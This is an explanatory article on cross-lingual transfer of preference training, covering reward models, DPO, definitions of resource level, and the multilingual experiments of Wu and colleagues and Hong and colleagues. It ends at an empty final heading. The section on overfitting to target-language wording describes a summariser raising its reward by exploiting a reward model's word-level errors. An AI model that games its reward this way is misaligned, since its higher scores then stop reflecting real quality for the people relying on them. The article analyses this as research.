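# Why high-resource pivot languages transfer preference signals better than low-resource languages

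## What a pivot language does in preference training

In preference training, developers show a language model pairs of answers to the same request and teach it to produce more of the kind that people prefer. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Most preference data are in English, and collecting more for every other language is expensive, so developers largely rely on the effects of English training carrying over to other languages, which they do unevenly. One common explanation is that English and other languages with plenty of text are better languages to teach in. Testing this explanation takes care because a language can help or hinder at several points in the process.

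A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually serves all of a model's languages. The standard set-up in *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026), for example, is a single vocabulary of 384,000 tokens. The tokeniser tends to split words into more tokens in languages that the vocabulary covers poorly. A language's average number of tokens per word is called its fertility.

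Multilingual models are pretrained on far more text in some languages than in others. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a family of multilingual text encoders, lists 6.11 trillion training tokens, including 4.12 trillion in English, 524 billion in Spanish and 0.64 billion in Irish. That is roughly 6,500 English tokens for each Irish one. The smaller training mixture in *TokEval* (2026) has 266 times as much Russian as Tamil, a gap that mimics those in real datasets. All the languages in a model share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so preference training in English can change the model's answers in Tamil.

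### From pairs of answers to a better model

A preference pair has a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good sample answers, draw two new answers from it for each prompt, and ask people which is better. They then train a reward model on these judgments. The reward model is normally a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for a prompt and an answer.

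The link between numbers and verdicts comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer y_w at σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training makes the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

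−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

If both answers get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the reward margin, which is the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change the loss, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best attainable model either. A Thai prompt is a different prompt from its English original, so a reward model could score all Thai answers below all English ones and still rank the Thai answers perfectly. A low average score in a language therefore doesn't prove that the model ranks answers in that language badly.

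Developers can put a reward model to work in two ways. Best-of-n selection leaves the language model as it is: the model produces n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the top score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that its own answers score higher. Since a model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, the quantity to maximise includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, known as the reference model:

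r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the model being trained, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, and β controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result. For any reward, the model that maximises the penalised quantity has the form

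π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry loss:

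−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The term β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of one answer from −45 to −40 and lowered that of another from −48 to −50. Their implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.2, so the reward margin is 0.7 and the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the first answer is 0.67. Anyone with both the trained model and the reference model can calculate implicit rewards for text in any language, including languages absent from the preference data. An English-trained DPO model can therefore score Swahili answers without further training, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that the scores will be good.

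*TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls this loss the foundation of modern preference alignment. However, according to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the loss matches reinforcement learning only if an implicit assumption holds.

### Four jobs for a pivot

The word "pivot" comes from machine translation, where a system with no Korean–Swahili examples may translate through English. In preference training, a pivot is any language through which the signal for other languages passes, and it can have one of four roles.

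A pivot language can be the language of the training judgements. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on judgements in one language, the source language, and used it unchanged to improve answers in another, the target language. They assume that a good English answer is still good when translated into Spanish, and that multilingual pretraining lets the reward model handle both languages. Among their six languages, English was most often the best source.

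A pivot language can also be the language of the prompt when answers are scored. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) sample answers to a prompt in another language, such as Russian, in that same language. They then compute each answer's implicit reward as though it replied to the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to answer only in Russian. The scorer learned its preferences from English instructions, so this keeps the prompt in the language of its training, although the answer is still in Russian.

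The pivot can also be the language of a reference answer. For example, the system compares a Swahili answer with an English answer to the same question and gives it more credit the more closely the two agree. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava et al., 2026) lists this kind of reference reasoning, along with translations, judges and the outputs of teacher models, among the ways researchers transfer English reasoning skill to other languages. The method does not require human preferences, but it depends on the English answer being correct. If that answer is wrong, the same mistake earns credit in every language.

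Lastly, the pivot can be an intermediate for translation. Researchers may translate English preference pairs into the target language and train a reward model there (translate-train), or translate a finished answer into English and score it there. Yang and colleagues warn that translation can leave artefacts and distort the signal. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) also cites work on machine translation in which English was not always the best pivot.

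English can play several roles in one experiment. Yang and colleagues started with a model trained on English preference pairs, which then scored answers under English prompts, so a gain in Russian might come partly from each. They can separate the two effects because they also scored answers under the Russian prompt. To test whether one language is a better source than another, an experiment must change the language of the training judgements and hold everything else fixed.

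### High-resource and low-resource

A language's resource level is the amount of text and labelled data that exists for it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts the world's languages into six classes, counting labelled datasets in two large catalogues and using the number of Wikipedia pages to estimate the amount of unlabelled text. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, or 88% of the total, with almost no labelled or unlabelled data.

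Most later work uses a simpler measure, a language's share of the web. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) uses Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It classes a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource above 0.1%, low-resource above 0.01%, and extremely low-resource below that. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) also draws a line at 0.1%, but applies it to a survey of websites in which Hindi has 0.04%. Hindi is therefore low-resource there but medium-resource in *ChatGPT Beyond English*. *Lost in Translation* (2023) puts English alone in the top class and Korean, Hindi and Bengali in the middle. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) calls Korean, Thai and Chinese low-resource, which is defensible if it refers to preference labels but would be badly wrong as a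 description of how much Chinese a model has seen in pretraining.

| Language | Share of web archive, 2023 | Level by that share | Labels elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.88% | high | class 5 (Joshi and colleagues) |
| Chinese | 4.87% | high | low (Wu and Choudhury) |
| Korean | 0.65% | medium | class 4 (Joshi and colleagues); low (Wu and Choudhury) |
| Thai | 0.41% | medium | low (Wu and Choudhury) |
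| Hindi | 0.16% | medium | low (*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*) |
| Bengali | 0.093% | low | class 3 (Joshi and colleagues); medium (*Lost in Translation*) |
| Telugu | 0.018% | low | "lower-resource" (Dobler and colleagues) |
| Swahili | 0.0077% | extremely low | class 2 (Joshi and colleagues) |

Researchers have long disagreed about what "low-resource" means. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticized the field for never defining the term and for applying it to anything that was not English. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers and found no consensus on a definition. The most common criterion was data, most often a lack of labelled data, but some papers used the number of speakers or experts, money and politics, or the software available.

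The web shares are rough estimates. Common Crawl counts the main detected language of each HTML page. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. A given model's training data may match none of these figures. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares one model with about 5% non-English text in pretraining and another with an estimated 40–50%, so whether a language counts as high-resource depends on the base model as well as on the web. Korean is a mid-resource language by most counts, and a result for Korean is weak evidence about Swahili.

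### Source effect and target effect

Suppose researchers train three models on the same preference pairs, one in English, one in Korean and one in Swahili, and test each model in all three languages. The numbers below are invented, and each is a gain in percentage points over the untrained model.

| Trained in ↓ / tested in → | English | Korean | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14 | 9 | 3 |
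| Korean | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Swahili | 12 | 9 | 5 |

Each row shows the source effect, which is how much training in one language helps across all three. Each column shows the target effect, which is how much one language gains from training in any of them. Every row adds up to 26, so the three languages are equally good sources. The columns add up to 38, 29 and, for Swahili, 11. Swahili is a poor target, perhaps because the base model writes it badly. Each language also gains two extra points from training in itself.

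Swahili judgements train a model as well as judgements in any other language, as the Swahili row shows. The Swahili column is low throughout, so scores are low when models are tested in Swahili, whichever language the judgements were in. Someone who ran only the same-language experiments would see 14 points for English and 5 for Swahili, and might wrongly conclude that Swahili judgements carry a weaker signal.

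The donor score, a common way to rate a language as a source, makes the opposite mistake just as easy. It averages the language's row but leaves out the language's own column. On the invented numbers, English scores 6, Korean 7.5 and Swahili 10.5, so Swahili looks like by far the best source. This happens only because English's average leaves out its easiest test and Swahili's leaves out its hardest.

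Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this score in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*. Without training any model, they put four worked examples in one language into the prompt and asked a question in another, repeating this for up to 18 languages on seven tasks with six models. English was the strongest target and among the weakest sources, while Thai, Telugu and Bengali showed the reverse pattern. The correlation between languages' scores as sources and as targets was −0.93. The same formulas give a correlation of exactly −1 on the invented grid, where the sources do not differ, so the formulas themselves probably account for a good part of the published correlation. The paper also compares sources for one target at a time, which avoids this problem. English was the worst source in about 16% of these cases, where chance would give less than 10%.

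*Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) trained models on benchmark questions in one of eleven languages at a time and measured each target language's change from its own baseline. Hindi and Bengali gained an average of 0.72 points from training in other languages, compared with 1.38 for English and German. Training in Hindi or Bengali raised scores in other languages by an average of 0.97 points, compared with 1.40 for English or German. This second gap is, if anything, too small, because each source's average leaves out its own language as a target, which raises the average for languages that gain little as targets. Both the source and the target seem to matter in this experiment, with the target accounting for most of the variation. However, the models were trained on correct answers to questions, not on preferences.

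An experiment with English as its only source language can't show whether English transfers better than other languages. Wu and Choudhury trained a reward model on English judgements of Reddit answers about legal problems, and it ranked 60% of Korean pairs, 63% of Thai pairs and 61% of Chinese pairs correctly. Reward models trained in each of those languages scored 69%, 66% and 67% respectively, which shows an advantage for training in the target language. These figures don't show whether Korean judgements would have worked better or worse for Thai than English ones did, because no model was trained on Korean and tested on Thai. Earlier research had the same gap. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* notes that two popular transfer benchmarks supplied training data only in English, and that most studies used English as their source by default.

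### What accuracy and win rate leave out

The percentages reported by Wu and Choudhury are pairwise accuracies, meaning the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. A perfect score is impossible when people disagree about which answer is better, and Wu and colleagues cite agreement between human raters of only 63% for English summaries and 67% for Spanish ones. Pairwise accuracy counts small and large reward margins equally. It is also measured on a fixed set of answers, whereas best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor the highest-scoring answers, even those unlike any in the test. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model has to work in the target language for the method to succeed, but that its accuracy there does not by itself explain how much the final model improves.

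The usual measure of the final model is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or machine judge prefers its answer to another model's. Win rates depend on the opponent. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the opponent is the target language's own model before preference training, so 50% means no improvement, and 60% in Turkish and 60% in English are gains over different starting points. These figures can be used to compare source languages for the same target language, but not to compare final quality across target languages. Judges also tend to favour long answers, so Yang and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate beside the plain one. A machine judge that is poor at Swahili will pull Swahili win rates towards 50% whatever the training language, so transfer to Swahili can look weaker than it is.

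## Reward models in six languages for summarising text

In an experiment published in November 2024, Wu and colleagues varied the language of the training judgements. They trained a separate reward model in each of six languages (German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) and used each model to improve summaries in all six. This gave 36 combinations of source and target language, including six where the two were the same.

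### How the experiment worked

The human judgements come from *SEAHORSE* (2023), a dataset of about 96,000 summaries of news articles and how-to guides. Raters answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary. Wu and colleagues used only the last question, whether the summary concisely represents the information in the article, because it covers the earlier ones. Each of their summarisation reward models therefore takes an article and one summary and predicts whether a rater would say yes, rather than learning from pairs of answers.

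The summaries come from mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, which the researchers first fine-tuned on ordinary articles and summaries in the target language. They then used the reward models to pick the best of 64 candidate summaries per article (best-of-n) and, separately, to train the model with reinforcement learning. A smaller chat experiment in English, Spanish and Russian used OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had compared answers. Its base model was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. Reinforcement learning barely worked on the chat data, so the useful evidence comes from best-of-n.

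Two much larger models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, compared each improved model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. People made the same kind of comparison for English and Spanish targets, 100 per combination for best-of-n and 250 for reinforcement learning. The larger models agreed with people 59% to 69% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other on such tasks.

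### Transfer works, and translation adds little

People preferred the improved summaries in every combination they judged, with win rates of 51.9% to 69.0% for best-of-n and 58.7% to 66.2% for reinforcement learning. In chat, a Spanish reward model raised English answers to a win rate of 71.4%, while an English reward model raised Spanish answers to only 52.0%. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is close to ten points either way, so the lowest of these win rates could reflect no improvement.

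An alternative to direct transfer is translate-train, which trains the reward model on translated judgements. Across the 30 pairs of different source and target languages, with best-of-n and PaLM-2-L as judge, direct transfer averaged 58.8% and translate-train 57.5%. Yang and colleagues later found that scoring answers directly had a similar advantage over translating them into English first.

However, the 1.3-point gap is very uneven across source languages. English judgements account for about three quarters of it. They averaged 64.7% in the five other languages when used directly and 58.7% after translation. Russian judgements did about two points better after translation. Direct transfer is clearly the better choice here for someone starting from English data, but the experiment doesn't establish a general rule.

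Transfer worked less well at the earlier fine-tuning stage. When Wu and colleagues also replaced the target language's fine-tuning examples with translations from English, the best-of-n summaries lost to those of the ordinary fine-tuned model in all five languages, with win rates from 14.4% to 47.1%. Reinforcement learning fixed this in every language except German. The poor results were partly due to mismatched style, because the English examples come from different kinds of articles.

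### How often English comes first

The evidence for English as the best source language is strongest in best-of-n summarisation judged by PaLM-2-L, where the English reward model ranked first for all six target languages. When GPT-4 judged the same method, the English model ranked first for four targets and the Turkish model for the other two. In chat, the English model ranked first for all three languages with both machine judges.

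Reinforcement learning produces different results. With GPT-4 as judge, the Vietnamese reward model was best for five target languages and the Turkish one for the sixth. With PaLM-2-L as judge, Vietnamese beat English for every target except Vietnamese itself. The six human rankings cover two summarisation methods and one chat experiment, each in two target languages. English came first in only one of them, though most of the differences between source languages were too small to distinguish with samples of that size.

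The table lists each source language's results alongside some factors that might explain them. The two averages cover all six target languages, including the source itself, which avoids the distortion in donor scores.

| Source language | Rank in mT5's pretraining text | Summaries in reward training | Agreement between raters | Average win rate, best-of-n (PaLM-2-L) | Average win rate, reinforcement learning (GPT-4) |
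|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 14,031 | 0.69 | 63.2% | 59.0% |
| German | 4 | 8,389 | 0.66 | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| Turkish | 5 | 7,855 | 0.74 | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Spanish | 3 | 8,741 | 0.74 | 58.9% | 58.1% |
| Vietnamese | 6 | 7,844 | 0.69 | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Russian | 2 | 7,679 | 0.76 | 55.5% | 56.2% |

The reinforcement-learning column may partly reflect how strongly each reward model affected training. Wu and colleagues used one value of β throughout and report the KL divergence between each trained model and its starting point. Vietnamese rewards moved the models by 1.98 on average and Russian ones by 0.56. Ranking the six source languages by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by GPT-4's win rates, except that English and Spanish change places. A weak result for Russian could then mean that its reward scores varied too little to outweigh the KL penalty. The PaLM-2-L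 win rates don't fit this explanation, though, because Spanish rewards moved the models three times as far as Russian ones and produced practically the same win rate.

### Explanations that failed

The researchers looked for a property of the source language that would predict its usefulness but did not find one. Pretraining coverage did not predict it, since Russian has the second-largest share of mT5's training text, after English, but did worst in both columns, while Vietnamese, which has the smallest share of the six, did best under reinforcement learning. The amount of fine-tuning data did not predict it either. Turkish was one of the better sources even though it had about 30,000 examples and English had 429,000.

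Similarity between source and target languages also did not explain transfer. Wu and colleagues tested whether win rates were higher when the two languages shared each of 123 features from a standard database of linguistic typology. Four features passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The test is insensitive because raw win rates differ more between targets than between sources. Still, Philippy and colleagues, using more languages and a different method, also found that linguistic similarity did not predict which examples helped.

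Wu and colleagues underrate the amount of reward data as an explanation. They dismiss it because the ranking of languages by data does not match their ranking by usefulness, but we should not expect an exact match with only six languages, five of which have nearly equal amounts. English has at least 60% more rated summaries than any other language and is the only clear leader in best-of-n. The differences in data are far larger in chat, with 22,076 English comparisons, 13,714 Spanish and 2,627 Russian, and both machine judges ranked the three sources in that order for every target.

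The researchers also trained a reward model on the English and German summaries together. This added 60% more data but raised the average win rate only from 63.2% to 63.4%. The gain should have been larger if data quantity alone explained the differences in transfer. Quantity also doesn't explain why Vietnamese leads under reinforcement learning.

### Accurate reward models that don't help

The most surprising failure is that the most accurate reward model usually did not produce the best summaries. The reward model trained in the target language (the native model) predicted held-out human ratings most accurately for five of the six targets. Yet in best-of-n with PaLM-2-L as judge, it was the best choice only for English. The contrast was sharpest for German. The English reward model predicted 62.2% of German ratings correctly, the lowest figure of the six, against 71.0% for the native model,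 but it produced better German summaries, with a win rate of 56.4% against 52.3%.

For each target language, the researchers ranked the source languages by accuracy and by win rate. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.1 with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

Later research makes this less puzzling for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a worse model than a less accurate reward model does. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between reward models' accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning was only 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks.

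For best-of-n, however, a separate proof in the same paper shows that perfect ranking is always optimal, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models' scores on its benchmark strongly predicted their best-of-n performance. The problem in the summarisation experiment is more likely to be how accuracy was measured. A yes-or-no prediction depends on whether the score is above a fixed threshold. If the English reward model scored all German summaries somewhat too high, it would misclassify many of them and still pick the right one out of 64. Wu and colleagues' figures can't confirm this, because they don't include within-article ranking accuracy for the six reward models.

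### More and better annotators

Wu and colleagues suggest that English leads because of "relatively higher annotator quantity and quality", citing *Beyond Counting Datasets* (Yu, Asai and colleagues, 2022). That survey reports that 70% of nearly 137,000 workers on the crowdsourcing site Prolific had English as their first language. Yu and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge the sentiment of product reviews in six languages. Without a language check, the workers were right 77% of the time in English and 55.2% in the other languages, where guessing would give 50%. When asked to translate a test sentence, a third of them pasted in machine translations.

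SEAHORSE instead used full-time, paid raters who were trained for the task and had to do well on a set of summaries with known ratings before they could start. On the question that Wu and colleagues used, two raters agreed 69% of the time in English and 76% in Russian. Russian answers were also more evenly divided between yes and no, so chance agreement doesn't explain the higher figure. By this measure, Russian had the most consistent judgements in the table, even though it was the worst source. Raters can agree and still be wrong, but these agreement rates give no sign that the English raters were better.

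Among the reward models trained on translated data, English judgements came first only for Spanish. Turkish judgements did better than English ones for German, as did German judgements for Russian and Turkish, and Russian judgements for Vietnamese. If English judgements were simply better, some of that advantage should have survived translation into German or Turkish. All these datasets went through the same translation system, so translation errors alone don't easily explain why English lost its lead.

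The remaining explanation is a difference in the material. English has more rated summaries, and they come from a wider range of systems because three of the nine summarisers in SEAHORSE work only in English. The English articles also differ from those in the other languages. Any of these differences could make the English reward model better at telling good summaries from bad ones. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed such differences in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* by translating one set of preference data into each language. English still led on average, so annotators cannot be the cause there. The annotator explanation is more plausible for chat, since Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) count OpenAssistant among the early datasets that suffer from low quality in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but no one has shown that OpenAssistant's English judgements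 are better than its Spanish ones.

### Overfitting to the wording of the target language

Wu and colleagues offer over-optimisation as a separate explanation for why a foreign reward model sometimes beats the native one. A reward model only approximates human preference. As training or selection raises its score, true quality first improves and then declines, because the higher scores increasingly come from the reward model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this effect with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods without a reward model, such as DPO.

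Suppose a German reward model overrates summaries that contain certain German words. A German summariser can exploit this error by using those words more often. If an English reward model similarly overrates certain English words, the German summariser will hardly ever produce them, so it could rarely exploit that error, and the English model would be safer.

Reward models do make word-level mistakes of this kind. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models by having them score single words as answers to short prompts. Most gave higher scores to more common English words, although the effect weakened for some prompts once the analysis accounted for whether words had positive or negative meanings.

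The evidence in the summarisation experiment is thin. Wu and colleagues report that foreign reward models win less often when the native reward model is the judge than when PaLM-2-L or GPT-4 is. That would happen even without overfitting, because the native reward model is then scoring summaries chosen or trained to maximise its own score. They also point to the weaker results of translated reward models, but admit that translation errors could explain them. Those results reverse for Russian, although the theory predicts that direct transfer should have the same advantage there.

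The paper's most direct test measures how well word counts alone can predict a reward model's scores. Word counts explained 65% of the variation (R² = 0.65) when reward models scored their own language and 63% when they scored another. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is tiny, and the paper gives no margin of error. Scores in an unfamiliar language may also be noisier, which would lower the second figure even if overfitting were the same.

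A more serious difficulty is that foreign reward models other than English had almost no advantage over native ones. If native reward models overfit to the wording of their own language, every foreign source should do better. In best-of-n with PaLM-2-L as judge, the five non-English targets averaged 59.3% with their native reward model, 59.6% with the other non-English ones and 64.7% with the English one. Under reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 as judge, native reward models were slightly ahead of foreign ones, at 59.0% against 58.4%. Wu and colleagues also found no clear relation between win rates and how far a model had moved, and say that they did not observe over-optimisation. Overfitting may explain the results for individual combinations, but it cannot account for the lead of English.

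A later result supports part of the idea, since it shows that training in other languages can avoid a bias that comes with English data. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on about 32,000 English comparisons and another on about 8,000 in thirteen other languages, and tested both on English benchmarks. The non-English model was more accurate on RM-Bench, at 82.4% against 79.9%, mainly because long answers misled it less. When the rejected answer was the longer one, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the other model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. However, the bias is towards length, which a summariser can exploit in any language, and a different company supplied the annotators for the non-English data. The English reward model also scored higher on a second benchmark and was much better for training another model. It raised that model's win rate on the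 Arena Hard test from 62.4% to 87.0%, compared with 69.8% for the non-English reward model.

### No low-resource source

All six languages are relatively well resourced, so the experiment does not compare high-resource with low-resource sources. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern might change with lower-resource sources. Among the six, languages with less pretraining text were not consistently worse sources, as the results for Turkish and Vietnamese show.

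Later studies have included lower-resource languages as both targets and sources. *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable on low-resource Indian languages, so the successful transfer among six large languages does not extend to every target language. Dobler and colleagues trained models on reasoning problems in languages that included lower-resource ones, and Bengali was the best source for Chinese with two of their base models.

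## The same preference data in five languages

Unlike the summarisation experiment, Hong and colleagues (NAACL 2025) used the same preference pairs in every language, and English still gave the best results. Their explanation is that training in English disturbs a multilingual model's internal representations less than training in other languages does.

### One dataset, four translations

The researchers pooled five English preference datasets and kept about 86,000 pairs for training. More than half of the pool came from a synthetic collection in which language models wrote the answers and ArmoRM, an English reward model, chose between them. The researchers then used the translation model X-ALMA to translate every pair into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. For each language, they trained one reward model from each of two small multilingual models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B.

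They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Its four categories are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, which covers maths and several programming languages. RewardBench is in English, so they translated it too. An appendix adds the larger Qwen2.5-7B and reports how every reward model performed in every language.

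For each test language, the table gives the average accuracy of the reward model trained in that language, then that of the English one.

| Test language | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 → 79.3 (+4.3) | 75.5 → 78.1 (+2.6) | 81.0 → 80.1 (−0.9) |
| Italian | 73.0 → 79.0 (+6.0) | 75.8 → 79.0 (+3.2) | 79.1 → 80.0 (+0.9) |
| Korean | 67.3 → 71.6 (+4.3) | 68.5 → 72.8 (+4.3) | 72.7 → 73.3 (+0.6) |
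| Chinese | 65.6 → 70.2 (+4.6) | 69.4 → 72.2 (+2.8) | 69.6 → 70.7 (+1.1) |

English won all eight comparisons on the 3B models, which are the basis of the paper's argument. On the 7B model, its lead shrank to about a point or less, and it lost in Spanish.

The effect of the source language follows the same pattern. Averaged over all five test languages, including English, the English reward model beat the next-best source by 4.1 points on Llama and 2.1 points on the smaller Qwen. On the 7B model, the Spanish reward model scored 79.1% against 78.8% for English, and was the best of the five for Spanish, Italian and Chinese. The English lead disappeared when the base model roughly doubled in size, so it is hard to treat as a general property of English.

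The averages also hide large differences between categories, above all in Chinese. On Llama, the English reward model was 26.7 points better than the Chinese one at Chinese reasoning and 14.0 points worse at Chinese chat. The gaps on Qwen2.5-3B were 16.9 and 11.1 points. Without reasoning, English's average lead across the eight 3B comparisons drops from 4.0 points to 1.5, and in Chinese the English reward model falls behind the Chinese one on both models. On all three base models, the English reward model was the worst of the five at Chinese chat, scoring 55% to 59%, where guessing would score 50%. Hong and colleagues don't explain this.

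### Do the languages collapse into one another?

The proposed explanation starts from a general idea about fine-tuning, that a model copes better with new tasks if it keeps more of what it learned in pretraining. To see how much each reward model had kept, Hong and colleagues used BeleBele, a reading test with the same passages in many languages. They gave a model one passage in all five languages and recorded the last hidden state for each, which is the vector of numbers that the final layer produces. They stacked the five vectors as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how far the rows extend along perpendicular directions, largest first. The result is the largest value's share:

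f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅).

If all five vectors point the same way, a single direction accounts for everything and f is 1, while five perpendicular vectors of equal length give an f of 0.2. The researchers interpret a rise in f as representation collapse, meaning that the model has begun to represent the five versions of the passage almost identically.

For example, suppose the English version of a passage has the vector (1, 0) and the Korean version has (0, 1). Both singular values are 1, so the share is 0.5. If training moves the Korean vector closer to the English one, to (0.6, 0.8), the singular values become 1.26 and 0.63, and the share rises to 0.67. If the Korean vector moves closer still, to (0.96, 0.28), the singular values become 1.4 and 0.2, and the share rises to 0.875.

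If five vectors of equal length had a cosine similarity of 0.5 between every pair, the share would be 0.38. If the similarity were 0.75, the share would be 0.50. The shares that Hong and colleagues plot for Llama lie roughly between 0.3 and 0.55, so the differences between reward models are not trivial. English training left the share closest to its value in the original model, and Korean training raised it most. Both effects were stronger in Llama, where training in the target language also fell further behind training in English.

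The measure is flawed because it depends on the vectors' length as well as their direction. If the English vector in the example grew to (3, 0) and the Korean one stayed at (0, 1), the share would rise to 0.75, although the two would still be perpendicular. A reward model that only lengthened one language's vectors would therefore appear to have merged the languages.

The link with accuracy is also only a correlation, across five reward models on each of two base models, and it is far from exact. Korean training caused the most collapse on Llama, but the Korean and Chinese reward models had nearly the same average accuracy (71.3% and 71.2%). The researchers did not test for causation, for instance by holding the hidden states in place while training on Korean to see whether accuracy recovered. So poor translations could be causing both the collapse and the lower accuracy, since garbled text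 may push the weights further from where they started and also teach worse judgement.

Wu and Choudhury intervened in the opposite direction, training a reward model on English preferences while also training it to make its representations of English text indistinguishable from those of Korean, Thai or Chinese text. A second component, the critic, learned to detect differences between the two sets of representations, and the language model learned to remove them. They also proved that, for a reward function that doesn't change too abruptly, the error in the target language is at most the error in English plus a term that grows with the distance between the two languages' distributions. Bringing the languages closer together should therefore help, as long as the model still ranks English answers well. With this training, average accuracy in the three target languages rose from 62.1% to 66.1%.

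This result shows that similar representations across languages are not harmful in themselves. A reward model has to keep good answers apart from bad ones, and f doesn't measure this because it compares versions of a single passage. The result doesn't refute the collapse account outright, because the method matches whole collections of text and doesn't force each passage to match its translation.

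### Token lengths as a sign of multilingual skill

Preserving the original representations helps only if they were good to begin with. To argue that they were, Hong and colleagues looked at token embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens in a model's vocabulary. Some models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. In such a model, the score for token i as the next token is

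‖h‖ · ‖eᵢ‖ · cos θᵢ,

where h is the hidden state, eᵢ is the token's embedding and θᵢ is the angle between them. The length ‖eᵢ‖, or norm, therefore affects how readily the model produces the token, and earlier research links uneven norms to uneven pretraining data.

The researchers compared the norms of English tokens with those of tokens in the other four languages. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained mostly on English, the distribution of English norms was visibly different from the others, especially Korean and Chinese. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, the distributions largely overlapped, with most norms between 0.8 and 1.3.

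That is reasonable evidence that Llama and Qwen were trained on enough Korean and Chinese to learn the tokens properly. It is much weaker evidence about the hidden states, which depend on all the layers above the vocabulary, and it doesn't directly show whether those states help to judge answers. If the account is right, preserving representations should matter less in a model like OLMo, which handles other languages poorly. This could be tested, but Hong and colleagues didn't train reward models on OLMo or SmolLM.

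### From better scores to better answers

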